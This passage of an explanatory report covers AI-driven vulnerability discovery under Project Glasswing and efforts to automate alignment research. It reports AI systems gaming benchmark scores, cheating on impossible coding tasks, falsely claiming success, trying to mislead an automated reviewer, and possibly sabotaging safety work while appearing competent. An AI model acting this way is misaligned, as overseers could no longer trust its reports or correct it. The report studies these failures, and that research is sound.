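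Some people had seen no difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and Epoch AI gives two reasons. Some evaluators had tested an earlier version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5, and many of the tests were so easy for both models that their scores were near the maximum. The difference was clearer on harder tasks. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found the most significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. Mythos Preview completed one of these simulations in 3 of 10 attempts, and no other model had completed it.

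The evidence on discovery is less clear. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing also paid for much more searching, so Epoch AI could not tell how much of the increase came from the better model. AISLE reported that even small open models could recognise several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic showcased, although recognising a flaw may be easier than finding it in a large program. Mythos Preview reported five vulnerabilities in curl, a heavily audited data-transfer library, but four turned out not to be vulnerabilities and the other was low-severity. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model did better than earlier AI tools.

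This division is awkward for a programme meant to favour defenders. Attackers need exploits, while defenders mainly need to find and fix flaws. If the advance was mostly in exploit development, keeping the model away from attackers did more good than giving it to defenders, who could have done much of the same work with a larger budget and models already on sale. Defenders also benefit somewhat, because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real. Epoch AI thinks fewer false alarms and better severity judgements may matter in practice, since they save the people who check reports a lot of time.

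### How long the lead lasted

There is no single date on which the head start ended, because different people got comparable models at different times.

| Event | Days after 7 April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Outsiders reportedly start using Mythos Preview | 0 |
| Anthropic releases a model of the same class to the public, with cyber safeguards | 63 |
| Anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro | 211 |

Many of the partners had also used Mythos Preview for several weeks before the announcement.

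The Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data to limit misuse. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for its predecessor. Moonshot released the model on 23 October and, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), made its weights public on 4 November.

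That is almost exactly seven months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The gap happens to match Epoch AI's estimate of how far ahead of trend the model was. But one score of 81% doesn't show that Kimi had caught up. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview also got similar scores on tests that were too easy to separate them. If Kimi is weaker at real attacks, defenders' lead over users of open-weight models is longer than seven months.

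Moonshot's precaution had a modest effect. Removing the material lowered the model's score by 9.5 points, but the new version still scored 48 points higher than its predecessor. Someone who downloads the weights may be able to train some of the missing knowledge back in. Restricting one company's best model therefore gives defenders more time, but how much depends on other developers.

### How fast defenders repaired what they found

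A maintainer can fix a single bug in much less than seven months. Anthropic reported in May that serious bugs found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. But the project was only about six weeks old, and that average couldn't include bugs that were still unpatched.

The counts from open-source projects suggest a much slower process. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of the flaws its models have found in these projects. Coopersmith (2026) recorded the figures in May in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

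| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Of those, patched | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 150 flaws a week and maintainers patched about 23. At that rate, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the flaws already reported. Most of the candidate flaws had not reached a maintainer. The dashboard listed 37,966 candidates in November, and outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of them. The firms judged 94.2% of those they reviewed to be real.

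In the extended model above, shared progress helps the defender only if it repairs more than half of the flaws it finds. A repair rate of twelve per cent of reported flaws is far below that, and closer to the worst column of the table. The comparison is rough, because some of the reports Anthropic sent without outside checks may be wrong, and some real flaws matter very little. Anthropic also says it probably misses patches that maintainers release without announcing them.

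In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier found it odd that almost none of the flaws had been patched, and objected that Anthropic was withholding details and asking for trust. Anthropic says it withholds details because publishing a flaw before it is fixed would put users at risk. When Garrity examined the records about five months into the project, the dashboard listed 421 patched flaws, but the detailed ledger listed only 202. By either count, a large majority of the reports remained unpatched.

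The bottleneck is people, who have to reproduce each flaw, judge how serious it is, write a report, and then design and test a repair. Many open-source maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Garrity found that, where both ratings were available, Claude had rated 91.5% of the flaws as high or critical, but the maintainers gave only 51.3% of them those ratings. A model that overstates severity takes maintainers' limited time away from the flaws that matter most. This is a failure of the loyalty assumption, which requires the trusted side's AI to work correctly as well as to be on the right side.

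Patching went much faster where companies were fixing their own software. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched a scanning tool for business customers, those customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a model already on general sale, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Open-source maintainers had patched less than a third as many by November. Anthropic attributes the speed largely to the companies' control over their code. For defenders with that control, the ability to make repairs may matter more than early access to the strongest model.

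### After the patch

A patch protects only the people who install it, and publishing one can show attackers where the flaw was. According to a summary of research by Anthropic, a large share of real harm comes from publicly known flaws that people have patched on only some devices. A model that is unusually good at developing exploits makes the time between a patch's release and its installation more dangerous, because the attacker no longer has to discover the flaw.

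Attackers seem to be getting faster. *'This, I'm sorry to say, is just the opening chapter'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports VulnCheck's finding that the median time between a flaw's publication and its exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. The number of vulnerabilities published in 2026 passed 100,000 in November, more than double the total for 2025. But the records don't show which ones AI found, and the number of flaws flagged for urgent patching has not grown much. Defenders have more work, but the danger has probably not grown in proportion to the number of published vulnerabilities.

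Installing patches faster also carries risks. Brian Moynihan, the chief executive of Bank of America, blamed recent banking failures on real-time security patching linked to AI, according to *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages* (Betz, 2026). *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) cites a report that sources from Wall Street and the National Security Agency (NSA) gave Congress a similar explanation for a wider series of outages in November. One congressional official said organisations were installing more patches at once than their systems were designed to handle.

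That explanation probably doesn't cover everything that failed that month. Lichtenberg notes that Microsoft traced its nearly 24-hour outage to a bug in a July update, while the US transport secretary blamed routine maintenance for a halt to all flights. Still, the banks' experience suggests that defenders can speed up only so much, because skipping tests to beat attackers may cause some of the disruption they are trying to prevent.

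### Who gains more from the next model

Restricted access can only delay attackers, so over the longer term the proposal depends on the conversion assumption. The argument that defenders gain more starts with their access to the source code, the tests and the original developers. Attackers of closed software usually have none of these. Defenders can also repair a flaw once for everyone. When Mozilla fixes Firefox, an automatic update can protect millions of people, while an attacker still has to break into each target.

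Defenders can also search a program for flaws before they release it, while no attacker has it. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's terms, that would let them find nearly every flaw, provided they remove flaws faster than new code adds them. Formal verification, the best reply to the symmetry thesis, could go further. But a proof covers only the properties that somebody has specified, and it doesn't update old software already running.

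Old software is a large part of the problem. Hospitals, factories and banks often run systems that are hard to replace and risky to change, and some no longer receive updates. Even a perfect method for writing new programs would take years to reach these systems. In March 2026, before the Mythos announcement, three prominent security leaders told Otto that AI was finding bugs faster than anyone could fix them and that most organisations weren't prepared (*Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'*, 2026).

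Access to defence is also uneven. About 200 organisations had Glasswing access by June, while attackers can choose from millions of targets. A small company benefits when its suppliers patch their products, but it may have nobody to install the patches or check the software it wrote itself. Lindner expects smaller companies to fall behind for this reason. A capability gain could therefore make the average system safer while leaving the weakest systems, which attackers often look for, in more danger.

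The evidence supports the long-run case for defenders more than the claim that a few months' head start is enough. Companies that own their code have quickly fixed the flaws AI found, as the optimistic argument predicts. Open-source maintainers have not, although much of the world's software depends on their work. At the rate they managed between May and November, each extra month of head start would bring about 100 more patches for a list of several thousand flaws, so paying for more maintainers and testers could do more good than another month of restriction.

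### Restricting the discoveries themselves

In December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic applied a similar approach to cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages secret and proves who sent them. They had told the US government about weaknesses that their models found, and the New York Times reported that the NSA asked them to pause their research. In *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026), the companies announced no pause, but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public.

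This restriction covers the discoveries as well as the models that made them. The timing assumption is harder to satisfy for a cryptographic weakness than for an ordinary software flaw, because one cryptographic method may be built into thousands of products, and replacing it can take years. If the weakness affects encryption, a later repair can't protect messages that an attacker has already recorded. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026), supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, arguing that nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

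## Using AI to speed up alignment research

Giving defenders a new model first can work because attackers have to wait for it. But inside an AI company, the safety teams usually get each new model at about the same time as the teams building the next one, and both use it to write code and run experiments.

Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Suppose AI makes capability research ten times as fast and alignment research three times as fast. A year's worth of capability progress then takes about five weeks, during which alignment researchers do less than four months' worth of work. They fall further behind even though AI has tripled their speed. A plan to automate alignment research therefore depends on the conversion assumption. It also depends on loyalty, because people will use the AI's findings to decide whether the next AI is safe.

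### Two feedback loops

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued for this plan in the essay *AI for AI safety* (2025), which describes two feedback loops. In the first, more capable AI speeds up capability research, which produces still more capable AI. In the second, people safely use capable AI to get better at making new levels of capability safe, judging how risky a development is, and holding development back when necessary. These improvements let them safely use stronger AI for the same three purposes. The second loop has to outpace the first or restrain it.

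Carlsmith states the conversion assumption explicitly. He thinks disaster is likely if safety work can't benefit from AI labour "in a comparable way", at least when alignment is fairly hard and nobody slows capability research much. He gives the example of alignment research still having to wait for human researchers when capability research no longer does.

A pause in capability research would add a timing assumption, since safety researchers could use the best existing model for months before anyone built a stronger one. It would also stop them from getting better AI, so the second loop would stall too. The timing of the pause therefore matters. Carlsmith describes a "sweet spot", a range of capability in which AI could radically improve safety work but could not yet disempower humanity, given the precautions people have taken. If people can manage only limited restraint, he suggests using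 it there, because each month of delay then produces much more safety research than an earlier month would.

He isn't sure that anyone will benefit from such a range. AI may become dangerous before it becomes useful enough, capabilities may pass through the range too quickly, or people may fail to get good safety work out of models that could do it. He also concedes that a plan to advance quickly until AI is almost dangerous, and only then stop, deserves scepticism. Early restraint might make later restraint easier by giving companies and governments practice.

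Two of Carlsmith's main objections concern the research itself. One is evaluation failure, where people can't tell good safety work from bad and so can't train or select an AI to do it well. The other is differential sabotage, where an AI with its own aims does worse work on safety than on other projects. An AI that did everything badly would be easy to notice, because the next model it helped build would be disappointing, but one that held back only on safety could look like an excellent researcher. Carlsmith also lists a more practical worry, that the abilities needed for safety research may arrive much later than those needed to automate capability research.

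Some people reject the plan altogether. Carlsmith quotes a 2024 critique by Leahy and colleagues, who say the plan has "an ordering error" because people need to solve alignment before they can safely use AI to help. He replies that it would be foolish to give up on AI labour now, before anyone has made a very serious attempt to use it well. A commenter on the essay objected that each developer has its own best model and its own limit on what it can handle safely. Carlsmith accepts that he left this out for simplicity, but the omission matters because the safety loop could outpace capability gains at one careful company and fall behind them at a rival.

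Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), starts from a similar worry about speed. It considers it plausible that AI will automate research and development, producing more and better AI in a runaway loop. People would then have very little time to notice and fix problems, so AI may have to take on more of the safety work.

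The plan also assumes continuity, meaning that general capability won't jump far without a large increase in inputs such as computing power and research effort. This lets developers test their methods on one generation of models before the next one arrives. But Shah and colleagues set no limit on how quickly the generations follow each other. If a safety test needs weeks of human judgement and a new model arrives every few days, making each model only slightly better than the last doesn't help much. The plan's four background assumptions don't include safety research speeding up as much as capability research.

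### Why capability research may gain more

The main reason to expect a gap is that capability researchers can more easily tell whether something worked. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains this by distinguishing crisp tasks from fuzzy ones. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing code for an experiment, has a clear standard of success that experts agree on. A fuzzy task, such as deciding what a research paper implies, has no such standard, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result.

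Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. Few people could define exactly what makes a picture show a bus, but nearly everyone can tell whether it does. The troublesome tasks are those that people systematically misjudge, because an AI that learns from their judgement also learns their mistakes.

Capability researchers can train a model, run a benchmark, change something and try again. Alignment researchers want to know whether a model would take harmful actions in real use. They can't safely find out by letting it try, so they have to rely on proxies such as staged tests, measurements of the model's internal activity, and experiments on weaker models. An AI can run thousands of these experiments, but someone still has to judge what the results show about the model people are worried about.

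Alignment research also has a different burden of proof. According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), mainstream AI research shows what a system can do, while alignment research has to show what nobody can make it do. A coding agent that solves 99.9% of its tasks is a success, but a model that behaves safely in 99.9% of cases still misbehaves 1,000 times in a million uses, and the rare failures matter most.

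It is unclear whether AI labour would speed up safety research or capability research more. Capability research may depend on enormous training runs, which need chips that AI labour doesn't supply. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* names computing power as one thing that could dampen the speed-up. Extra labour could help safety researchers more if they can learn what they need from small experiments that use little computing power. That is plausible for some safety work, but less so for research on failures that appear only after an agent has been working for days.

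Another argument that AI could help safety more than capabilities concerns mathematics. Mathematical theory has contributed little to deep learning over the past twenty years, because capability researchers can try many things and keep whatever works. A safety measure may have to work the first time, so a proof is much more useful to safety researchers. If AI becomes excellent at mathematics before it becomes excellent at AI research, then for a while people's ability to prove things about AI systems could grow faster than the systems' capabilities. The assumption that AI would become excellent at mathematics has held up well, since AI systems settled several famous open problems in the second half of 2026.

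The weak point of using AI to prove safety results is that someone must first state the problem mathematically. Very few alignment problems have a precise statement whose solution would help much, and finding one is often most of the work. If AI makes proofs easy to produce, it could help here too, because researchers could propose a definition, see what follows from it, and quickly discard it if the consequences are absurd. Another drawback is that better theory could advance capability research, for example if a deeper understanding of training led to a more efficient way to train.

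Both sides agree that AI helps most where results are easy to check, but they disagree about how much of alignment research can be made easy to check.

### Errors that survive review

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute consider what could go wrong even if the AIs doing the research aren't trying to sabotage anything. They imagine a sequence of agents, each more capable than the last. The first isn't scheming, meaning it isn't pursuing a hidden objective. It works with people to align the second agent, and together they produce an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the second agent isn't scheming either. If the probability is high enough, the developer deploys the second agent, which then helps to assess the third.

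This resembles the chains of overseers that Engels and colleagues studied, except that each agent supplies evidence about its successor instead of supervising it. If the researchers can't find a way to align the next agent, they at least know they have failed. Bowkis and colleagues worry more about a convincing but wrong assessment, because the developer would then go ahead.

Their argument begins with the two hardest judgements in such an assessment. One is how much a proxy, such as an honesty test, reveals about the real model. The other is how to combine many pieces of evidence that may share a flaw.

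The second judgement can change the answer a great deal. Suppose ten studies all find that a model is safe, and each would miss a scheming model 30% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about 6 in a million. Now suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and there is a 5% chance that this theory is wrong, which would make every study miss a scheming model. The chance that all ten miss it is then about 5%. The overall estimate can therefore be far too confident even if no single study contains a mistake.

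Scientists in other fields make such mistakes and usually correct them. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, until later experiments and Einstein's theory of relativity led them to abandon the idea. Alignment researchers may not get that chance, because an overly optimistic assessment can lead a developer to release a dangerous model before anyone finds the error.

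People write flawed alignment research too, so Bowkis and colleagues have to explain why AI would make this worse. They give five reasons why errors in AI-written research would be harder to catch:

- Training rewards the AI for work that people approve of, so the errors that remain tend to be those that people miss.
- AI makes mistakes that a person wouldn't think to look for. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under examination that it is in a test.
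- Copies of one model share blind spots, so their findings are more likely to be wrong together.
- AI produces far more research than people do. Reviewers have to hurry, and it becomes harder to see which results depend on each other.
- Some arguments about very capable AI may rest on concepts that people can't follow at all.

The problem grows if the AI also invents the measures of success, because a flaw in a measure affects every later study that aims for better results on it.

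There is already some evidence that AI systems doing research will misreport their work. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. People can often catch such behaviour today, but it may become harder to catch when the task is to judge an experiment, which has no pass-or-fail test.

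The paper's case is mostly theoretical and doesn't show that AI-written research would contain more errors overall. AI systems doing research also keep detailed logs of everything they try, an advantage that the five reasons leave out. The logs make their work easier to audit than a person's, provided someone has time to read them or can trust another AI to do it.

The possible remedies run into the same difficulty. A developer could train an AI on easier tasks, such as predicting the results of existing honesty tests, and hope that it also learns to design good new ones. But checking whether it has learned this requires the judgement that people lack. Debate and similar methods could break a hard question into easier parts, but existing versions have no method for combining the answers when their uncertainties are linked. An AI could also select a few key papers for people to read closely,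 but the readers would have to trust its selection.

Errors matter for the conversion assumption because they can set alignment research back further than capabilities research. A mistaken idea about how to improve a model usually leads to a poor benchmark score, and the researchers lose a few days. A mistaken idea about alignment can go unnoticed and become the basis for more work. So even if AI produced equal numbers of papers in both fields, it might not produce equal progress.

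### Nine AI researchers and a measurable problem

Anthropic has tested how well AI can do alignment research when the problem has a clear measure of success. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) takes weak-to-strong training as its research problem, as a stand-in for people supervising an AI more capable than they are. A weak model labels examples, and a stronger model learns from those labels even though some are wrong. The question is how much of its ability the strong model can still show.

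The score is the share of the performance gap that training recovers, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student trained on the teacher's labels} - \text{teacher}}{\text{student trained on correct labels} - \text{teacher}}$$

Suppose the weak teacher is right 60% of the time and the strong student would reach 80% if it learned from correct labels. If the student reaches 75% after learning from the teacher's labels, it has recovered 15 of the 20 points, so its PGR is 0.75. A student that only copies its teacher scores 0. The strong student can do better because it often already has some idea of the right answer, and a good training method brings this out instead of teaching it the teacher's mistakes.

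The teacher was a model with half a billion parameters, and the student had four billion. In the main task, both predicted which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days adjusting four methods from earlier work and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days, for a total of 800 hours. They proposed methods, ran experiments and shared code and findings on a forum. Their best method reached 0.97, and the work cost about $18,000.

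Many of the methods were fairly simple. One compared the teacher's labels with a pattern in the student's internal activity, treated the labels as more reliable where the two agreed, and trained mainly on those examples. Others were stranger, but Wen and colleagues could still understand them, and found that doing so took much less time than inventing them would have.

The copies did better when each began with a different vague suggestion, such as using interpretability tools. Without those suggestions, they soon settled on similar ideas, though they still reached almost three times the human score, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the work. Having to follow a fixed sequence of steps made them do worse, because they could no longer run a quick, small experiment before committing to a more demanding one.

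### How far the result carries over

The AI researchers' score of 0.97 could reflect tricks that work only on the task where they developed their methods. Wen and colleagues therefore tested the two best methods on new tasks, checking answers to mathematics problems and checking code. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, where the best human-tuned result was about half that. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on code, because it relied heavily on the student's first guesses, which were much weaker there.

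Wen and colleagues also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training systems. It improved the score by half a point, which could be due to chance. Anthropic's summary calls this method the most effective one, but the technical account identifies it as a method that had scored 0.78 and calls it only one of the top performers. So the trial shows that a good result on small models may not carry over to a large one, but it doesn't show that the 0.97 method fails on a large model. Wen and colleagues suspect that they failed to draw out Sonnet 4's knowledge, since they had tried only one simple way of asking it to choose between answers.

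The AI researchers also tried to game the score in ways the experimenters had not predicted. On mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and picked that answer. On code, some ran the programs to see whether they worked. Others found the correct labels by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. Some trained a model many times from different random starting points, kept the luckiest version, and used it to train the next one.

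Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries. But the AI researchers could submit unlimited answers and see each score, so even an honest search would tend to favour methods that happened to suit the test questions. The results on mathematics and code are therefore better evidence than the 0.97. Limiting submissions didn't solve the problem, because at any practical limit the AI researchers used their submissions more carefully and the same tricks reappeared.

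The experiment also gave the trusted side a large lead, because Claude Opus 4.6 was far more capable than either of the models it studied. A developer would want an AI researcher to work on models at least as capable as itself. Wen and colleagues also had the correct labels, which they needed to calculate the score. Nobody will have such labels for questions that only a superhuman AI can answer.

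Anthropic suggests a way to move beyond measurable problems. If the AI researchers found a weak-to-strong method that worked in general, people could use it to train better AI researchers for fuzzy work, with imperfect human judgement as the weak teacher. This would be a step forward, but the objection from Bowkis and colleagues still applies. To know that the method had worked on fuzzy tasks, people would have to be able to recognise good fuzzy work. The strong student would also have to see through the weak teacher's mistakes, and it may not be able to do that when everyone shares the same error.

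A method that makes a model better at checking mathematics and code could also help capability research. Carlsmith lists among his minor concerns that efforts to use AI for safety may further accelerate capabilities. This concern matters more here because the score in this experiment measures the student's performance, which capability researchers also want to improve.

### Repairing ten known failures

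A follow-up in August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), used problems closer to ordinary safety work. AI systems acting as researchers tried to train small open-weight models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy, compliance with jailbreaks, and revealing private information.

For each failure, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods and tried to improve scores on three to five benchmarks at once. Each training run took about 30 minutes on one chip. A method scored zero unless it improved every benchmark, and Chen and colleagues rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. Chen and colleagues also tested the results on a benchmark that the Claude copies never saw, in simulated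 conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

The leading method for each of the ten failures beat the untrained model on the unseen benchmark. The methods Chen and colleagues chose to test further also worked on the larger models and helped in almost all the simulated conversations. Using several benchmarks mattered, because when the AI researchers had only one to improve, the result didn't generalise. This supports the view that the quality of measurement limits how much an AI researcher can achieve.

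To compare the AI with people, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the AI took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead.

The comparison favored the AI researchers. Each person had up to eight hours to produce an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing a result, while the AI researchers could try, fail and adjust. Their figure was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so some of their lead is luck. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both improved every benchmark and passed the check on general abilities, which suggests that succeeding on the first try was very hard. Chen and colleagues treat the results as evidence for dividing the work, rather than as a direct contest. People would choose or build the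 benchmarks, AI would search for promising methods, and people would refine those methods.

The difference in cost is harder to dismiss, since an AI researcher cost about $4 an hour to run and the human participants received $150 an hour. In another test, the AI researchers did no better when they started from a person's idea than when they chose their own direction. For problems with good benchmarks, the benchmarks may already be scarcer than human ideas.

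The AI researchers appear to have cheated less often than in April, though some cheating may have gone undetected. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4%. Most of these involved resubmitting the same model in the hope of a luckier score. Ten involved training data that imitated the benchmarks, and eight involved attempts to mislead the automated reviewer. None of the confirmed attempts became a reported method.

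But other copies of Claude Opus 4.8 approved each method and confirmed suspected cheating, so shared blind spots could have hidden some cheating. Chen and colleagues add that their AI researchers weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

### A weaker researcher and a stronger subject

In these experiments the AI researcher was much more capable than the model it worked on. In one early trial, Chen and colleagues instead had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, which scored slightly higher than Sonnet 5 on an index of general capability (158 to 156). The unfinished model had been through some initial safety training but not most of Anthropic's usual process.

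Sonnet 5 could write training examples but couldn't change the training method. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 sets of examples. The best set had only about 2,400 examples, and training on it brought the model to 65% on a simulated audit covering the ten failures. The released version of Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full training, scored 72%.

This is the most relevant result so far for a developer who wants to use its current model to help align future ones. It suggests that an AI researcher can be useful without being more capable than the model it works on. But a two-point gap on the index is small, and the trial used the same kind of audit to guide the work and to measure the outcome. It covered ten known failures, while Anthropic's full training has to deal with many more. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the improvements would survive further training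 on other tasks.

Chen and colleagues identify two limits that affect the race with capability research. An AI researcher can't improve a score for a failure that nobody has discovered, and a trait too minor to measure in one model could be dangerous in its successor. Serious failures may also appear only during days of independent work, so each experiment would take far longer than 30 minutes. In that case, they expect alignment research to keep advancing, but perhaps more slowly than capability research, which gets feedback more easily.

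### How fast safety research would have to be

The economist Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, shows how much depends on that difference in speed. The model follows an AI company from when AI can fully automate software engineering to when AI beats top experts at almost everything. The company divides its growing computing power between customers, capability research and safety research. Most of the model's numbers are judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

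In the main scenario, the journey takes 18 months at full speed and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. By the end, AI has made capability research ten times as fast for the same computing power. Safety research gets no such boost, so a given share of the company's computing power adds the same amount of protection each month at the end as at the start. The scenario therefore assumes a severe failure to convert AI capability gains into faster safety research.

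Gan asks whether a regulator could keep two promises at once. One is a limit on the risk of catastrophe in any month, and the other is that development will fall no more than 12 months behind the full-speed schedule, so that rivals don't overtake. The risk from the final model, before any safety research, is about 57 times the limit. Safety knowledge reduces risk by a constant percentage for each unit added, so the company needs ln 57, or about 4.05 units. If it put all its computing power into safety, it could add at most 0.236 units a month. The least time it needs, in months, is

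$$T = \frac{4.05}{0.236\,a}$$

where *a* is the productivity of safety research compared with the main scenario. The company has 30 months in all: 18 at full speed plus 12 of permitted delay.

| Productivity of safety research (*a*) | Least time needed | Can both promises hold? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 34 months | No |
| 0.57 | 30 months | Borderline |
| 1 | 17 months | Yes |
| 2 | 9 months | Yes |

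Meeting the deadline in this formula isn't enough to keep the promises, because the company also has to use some computing power to build the next models. Gan finds a policy that works whenever productivity is at least 0.69. Under this policy, the company devotes a year entirely to safety research, then resumes the original development schedule and puts all its spare computing power into safety. At a productivity of 0.69, this leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe. The model does not determine whether the promises can be kept when productivity is between 0.57 and 0.69.

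A modest difference in productivity can therefore determine whether the plan is workable or impossible, and nobody has measured this productivity. If it were zero, one rule that stretches development from 18 months to 30 would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because dangerous models would be in use for longer and nobody would have learned how to make them safer.

Gan also considers what happens if safety research becomes more productive as AI improves, so that a later pause would get more done. Even when productivity tripled by the end, the best time to start a 12-month pause was still right away, because early discoveries protected every later model. Waiting helped substantially only if half of the early knowledge also became obsolete. In that case, the best time to start was about nine months in, and the pause cut the chance of catastrophe by 47.9 percentage points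 instead of 44.8.

Although this seems to count against Carlsmith's advice to save restraint for the period when AI is most useful, the two are compatible if the pause comes early in that period. Gan's model begins when AI can already automate software engineering, which may well be within it. The model also describes a single company that follows the rules, and assumes that regulators can measure the risk they are limiting.

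### Measuring the two speed-ups separately

To test the conversion assumption, researchers would have to measure how much AI speeds up each kind of research. According to *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, published in March 2026, it was unclear whether AI raised the productivity of safety teams and other teams by different amounts. The paper recommends that companies start tracking this and suggests three ways to do it.

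The cheapest way to compare how much AI speeds up safety research and capabilities research is to regularly survey safety researchers and people who train new models. Companies could also compare how quickly AI improves at tasks from each kind of research, though most existing tests cover software engineering, which both kinds need. The strongest evidence would come from randomised experiments comparing people alone, AI alone, and the two together on tasks of both kinds. These experiments are expensive because they need skilled participants, and their results depend heavily on which tasks the researchers choose.

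Anthropic's two experiments show that AI can do some alignment research quickly and cheaply, but Anthropic didn't give the same AIs a capability problem with the same budget. They might have done just as well on it, or much better.

Even a fair comparison would probably overstate how much AI helps safety research, because progress is easiest to measure on problems that already have a score, and AI helps most on those problems. Bowkis and colleagues suggest two ways to study work that is harder to score. Researchers could give an AI the early notes from a project that finished after the AI's training data ends, and see whether it reaches conclusions that people now know to be right. Or they could give non-experts questions that only experts can answer, and test whether AI help leads them to the right answer or only makes them more confident in a wrong one.
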